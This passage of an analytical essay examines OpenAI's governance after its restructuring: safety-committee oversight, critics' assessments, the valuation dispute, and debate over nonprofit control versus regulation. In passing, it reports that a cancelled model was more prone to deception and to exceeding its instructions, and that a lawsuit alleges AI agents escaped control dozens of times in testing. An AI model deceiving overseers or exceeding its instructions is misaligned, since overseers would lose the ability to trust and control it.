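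In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions. The decision came just before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI can give up a profitable release for safety reasons, but weak evidence that the conditions work, because the SSC's role in it is unknown. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) called the company's decision "seemingly unilateral" and did not mention the committee.

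Two groups of critics have checked OpenAI's record against the agreements. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, assessed 20 commitments shortly before Christiano's appointment. It rated five as compliant, including the SSC's power to halt releases, and presumed compliance with eight more that had little public evidence either way. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the resources for the nonprofit and the independence of the PBC's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The *OpenAI Report Card* was harsher, concluding that OpenAI had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". Neither group had access to the SSC's records, so their findings are more reliable on visible matters, such as who sits on which board, than on how the committee makes decisions.

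On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI admitted to investors that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

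The lawsuit shows that a state is willing to act against OpenAI over safety, but Bonta is relying on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business. Press accounts mention neither a claim that OpenAI broke the MOU nor any role for the SSC. If the allegation about undisclosed incidents is true, the number of them that the company reported to the committee will matter a great deal.

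## How does her position compare with those of other critics?

Toner shares the main fear of most OpenAI critics, that commercial pressure will lead a company to break its safety promises, but she differs from them on the remedy. In 2024 she asked for public regulation of AI developers in general, while most opponents of the restructuring wanted to preserve or strengthen the nonprofit's legal powers over OpenAI. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, are wary of those powers and think a board like Toner's can harm both investors and its own cause. Regulation and nonprofit control mostly complement each other, because outside rules could give directors information that managers might withhold.

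### The legal case for nonprofit control

The fullest legal argument against the December 2024 plan is Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general that began the campaign of the same name in April. Its signatories include the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, law professors such as Lawrence Lessig, and former OpenAI employees including Daniel Kokotajlo. Neither Toner nor McCauley is on the list, but people stay off open letters for many reasons, so their absence is not evidence that they disagreed with it.

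The signatories argued that the nonprofit's mission is its legal purpose, and that building AGI is only one way to pursue it. Under Delaware law, they wrote, the people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose, and a transaction that clearly threatens it is not binding even if disinterested directors approve it. They argued that giving up control of a leading AI company was such a transaction, because control was the nonprofit's best means of influencing how AGI turned out.

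The signatories argued that no sale price could be high enough, because the nonprofit could not buy the same influence anywhere else. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

They also worried about who could go to court to protect the public's interest. While the nonprofit ran the business, the attorneys general could enforce its duty to the public. At an ordinary PBC, only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and most of them would presumably want more profit.

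Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the changes would strengthen the nonprofit, and that the new company would resemble Anthropic and xAI except that those companies "do not support a nonprofit". The reply was about money and did not address the signatories' complaint about control.

Toner's experience poses a problem for the letter's argument, because her board lost even though it had the legal powers the signatories wanted to preserve. The signatories partly anticipated this problem. They wrote that stopping the restructuring would not be enough, and they asked the attorneys general to make sure that directors had staff, a budget, regular updates and prompt answers from management.

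### The value of what the nonprofit gave up

Other critics concentrated on price. The 9 April petition to California's attorney general focused on fair market value for the nonprofit's assets, Goldman reported. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that the San Francisco Foundation helps lead, still had doubts about the valuation after the deal closed. According to a short summary in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Restructure*, the coalition saw partial progress but thought the nonprofit was not independent enough.

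The harshest estimate comes from *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. He put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought a case could be made for over $500 billion. He cited the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old profit caps came to about $272 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $728 billion under those caps. With 26% of the stock, it would receive $260 billion, or $468 billion less.

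The result depends on the size of the caps, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mowshowitz thought Levine's figure was too low, and OpenAI had raised more money since. If the caps came to $500 billion, the nonprofit's loss in the same example would be $240 billion. If OpenAI paid out less than about $370 billion in total, the nonprofit would do better with the stock even if Levine's figure were correct.

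A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that investors had been counting on OpenAI becoming a fairly normal company, and that without the change the nonprofit would have owned a large share of a much less valuable company. Mowshowitz had accepted that future investors might insist on uncapped shares, but he saw no reason to lift the caps for existing investors, including Microsoft. That is a good point, and OpenAI's general argument about needing capital does not answer it. However, Microsoft did give up some things in return, including its potential objections to the restructuring and its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

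Toner's documented complaints are about information and safety, not the nonprofit's assets. Whether a critic believes her testimony therefore doesn't determine whether they agree with Mowshowitz that the nonprofit got an unfair price.

### Judging the October 2025 outcome

In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain called the final structure "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the original plan. It most regretted the new terms for AGI. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's license did not cover them. OpenAI Group can now sell AGI as it sells other products, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even if those models reach AGI.

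The Not For Private Gain campaign was pleased that the attorneys general had made the company adopt OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. But the campaign did not think the promise was legally binding, because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the statement, gave his own view in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, recorded on 4 November 2025. He thought the outcome was certainly better than the December plan, but simply bad compared with what OpenAI should have been. He found it harder to say whether it was better than the structure it replaced. The host, Rob Wiblin, read out a listener's argument that the nonprofit's full control had been a fiction for years, and that directors might take narrower powers more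 seriously now that two states were watching. Whitmer called this "not a crazy reaction".

He also said OpenAI might have made an extreme opening offer in December so that its critics would welcome a compromise, though he did not know if it had. That possibility is a good reason not to judge the deal only by comparison with the December plan.

Whitmer called the nonprofit's loss of control over AGI "poignant", but thought its importance depends on how AGI arrives. A charity's right to step in would be very valuable if AGI transforms the world quickly, because whoever controls it could gain enormous power, but the right matters less if AI spreads gradually through the economy. Wiblin added that he expected governments to share out the gains through taxes, and did not want people to depend on charity from OpenAI. On that question he is closer to Toner's reliance on public institutions than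 to the campaign's original demands.

The consumer group Public Citizen was less forgiving and denounced the restructuring as soon as OpenAI announced it, Common Dreams reported. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, compared the new Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves the company's interests. Mowshowitz quotes him calling the Foundation's control "illusory" because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values" on the business.

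Weissman's evidence is weaker than his conclusion that the control is illusory. Toner's board did try to impose its values by dismissing Altman, but it failed, and that failure supports his conclusion better than the argument he gave.

Mowshowitz was angry about the money but "reasonably happy" with the control rights. He thought that if those rights lasted, they mattered more than the profits, but he doubted they would last. He believed that Altman had already captured the board, and that a nonprofit with unusual control over a very valuable company would always be under pressure to give it up.

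### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, offers a theory of where that pressure comes from. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for public companies' tendency to drop their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by making it "dirtier". Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it and takes the money. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore make the company dirtier before a bidder can.

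OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders, but it had given equity to its staff and to Microsoft. The chapter calls such people and firms "superstakeholders" because they want profits, as shareholders do, and can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's employees could easily find other jobs, and Microsoft supplied the company's computing power. In February 2024, employees sold shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. When the board dismissed Altman, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero.

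The argument in *Amoral Drift* is close to Toner's view that internal rules fail when enough money is at stake, but its implication for boards is gloomier. Toner stressed that Altman had withheld information from the directors. If *Amoral Drift* is right, even a perfectly informed board could have lost, because it could not run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's computers. The chapter describes its account of the crisis as partly speculative, and the directors' poor handling of the dismissal probably mattered too, alongside money.

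The chapter considers tying part of staff pay to safety results, but such results are hard to measure, and some dangers might appear decades after the shares had been paid out. It concludes, as Toner does, that people who think AI seriously threatens society should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

Hart and Zingales still saw corporate structure as useful despite drift. Both signed the April letter, and the defenses they suggest include an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation.

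### The case against guardians

Most critics feared that the nonprofit would do too little, but Fried and Reiter (2026) warn in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that it could do too much. They call directors like Toner "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors, answer to nobody else and can sacrifice investors' money for a social goal.

Their model case is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever arranged for the licensee to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, so the directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of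 what they wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when Altman's dismissal nearly destroyed the company and left him in charge, and safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors. They cite Toner and McCauley's own article in The Economist for the loss of safety staff. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he was not calling the directors bad people, but that they had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it".

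He also told Gioino that all the board members who cared about safety had gone. That is an exaggeration, because Adam D'Angelo, who voted with Toner to remove Altman, stayed on the board and was a member of the SSC when the restructuring closed. The claim that Altman's dismissal made OpenAI less safe is also hard to test. The two researchers whom Fried and Reiter name, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return, and they might have left anyway.

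Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring did not remove the danger, because the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors and control the company. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement as it stood in early 2026, where a large enough majority of stockholders could dismiss the guardians. Fried expected the threat of dismissal to make guardians back off from plans that investors strongly opposed. Toner fears that people responsible for safety will back off when money is at stake. Fried and Reiter concede that such a "kill switch" makes it more likely that guardians will do too little, and they do not claim to know whether OpenAI's version is good or bad for society.

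Two failures, one of them in the ice cream business, are not much evidence for a general rule. But the warning about competence is fair. Toner's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but that didn't help it plan for how his employees would respond.

### Whether the two remedies compete

Toner has not argued that companies should abandon structures like OpenAI's. When she and McCauley called for regulation in The Economist, they also applauded "genuine efforts in the private sector" to develop AI responsibly, in a passage that TIME quotes.

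The two remedies can conflict if lawmakers accept one in place of the other. In May 2023, when senators were considering rules for AI, Altman testified that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused on" its long-term mission. Nineteen months later, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Lawmakers who had relied on his assurance would have been left with very little protection, and this is a strong argument for Toner's side. Regulation would also apply to OpenAI's rivals. As Fried and Reiter point out, guardians at one or two companies may achieve little if other companies rush to take the profitable opportunities they turn down.

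Defenders of the nonprofit can fairly reply that charity law already existed, so the attorneys general did not have to wait for Congress. They obtained a power to halt a model before its release, whereas Toner's proposals on disclosure and liability would mainly help people find out about harm or be compensated for it. A board can also respond to a danger that no legislator foresaw, and Fried and Reiter themselves accept that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so quickly.

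Each remedy can also make up for some of the other's weaknesses. The independent audits and whistleblower protections that Toner proposed would give the SSC sources of information outside Altman's control. Whitmer and the law professor Michael Dorff suggested in Tech Policy Press that OpenAI Group's charter should define safe AGI, partly to give governments a template for regulation. They also wanted someone independent, either the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts, to enforce the company's duty to its mission.
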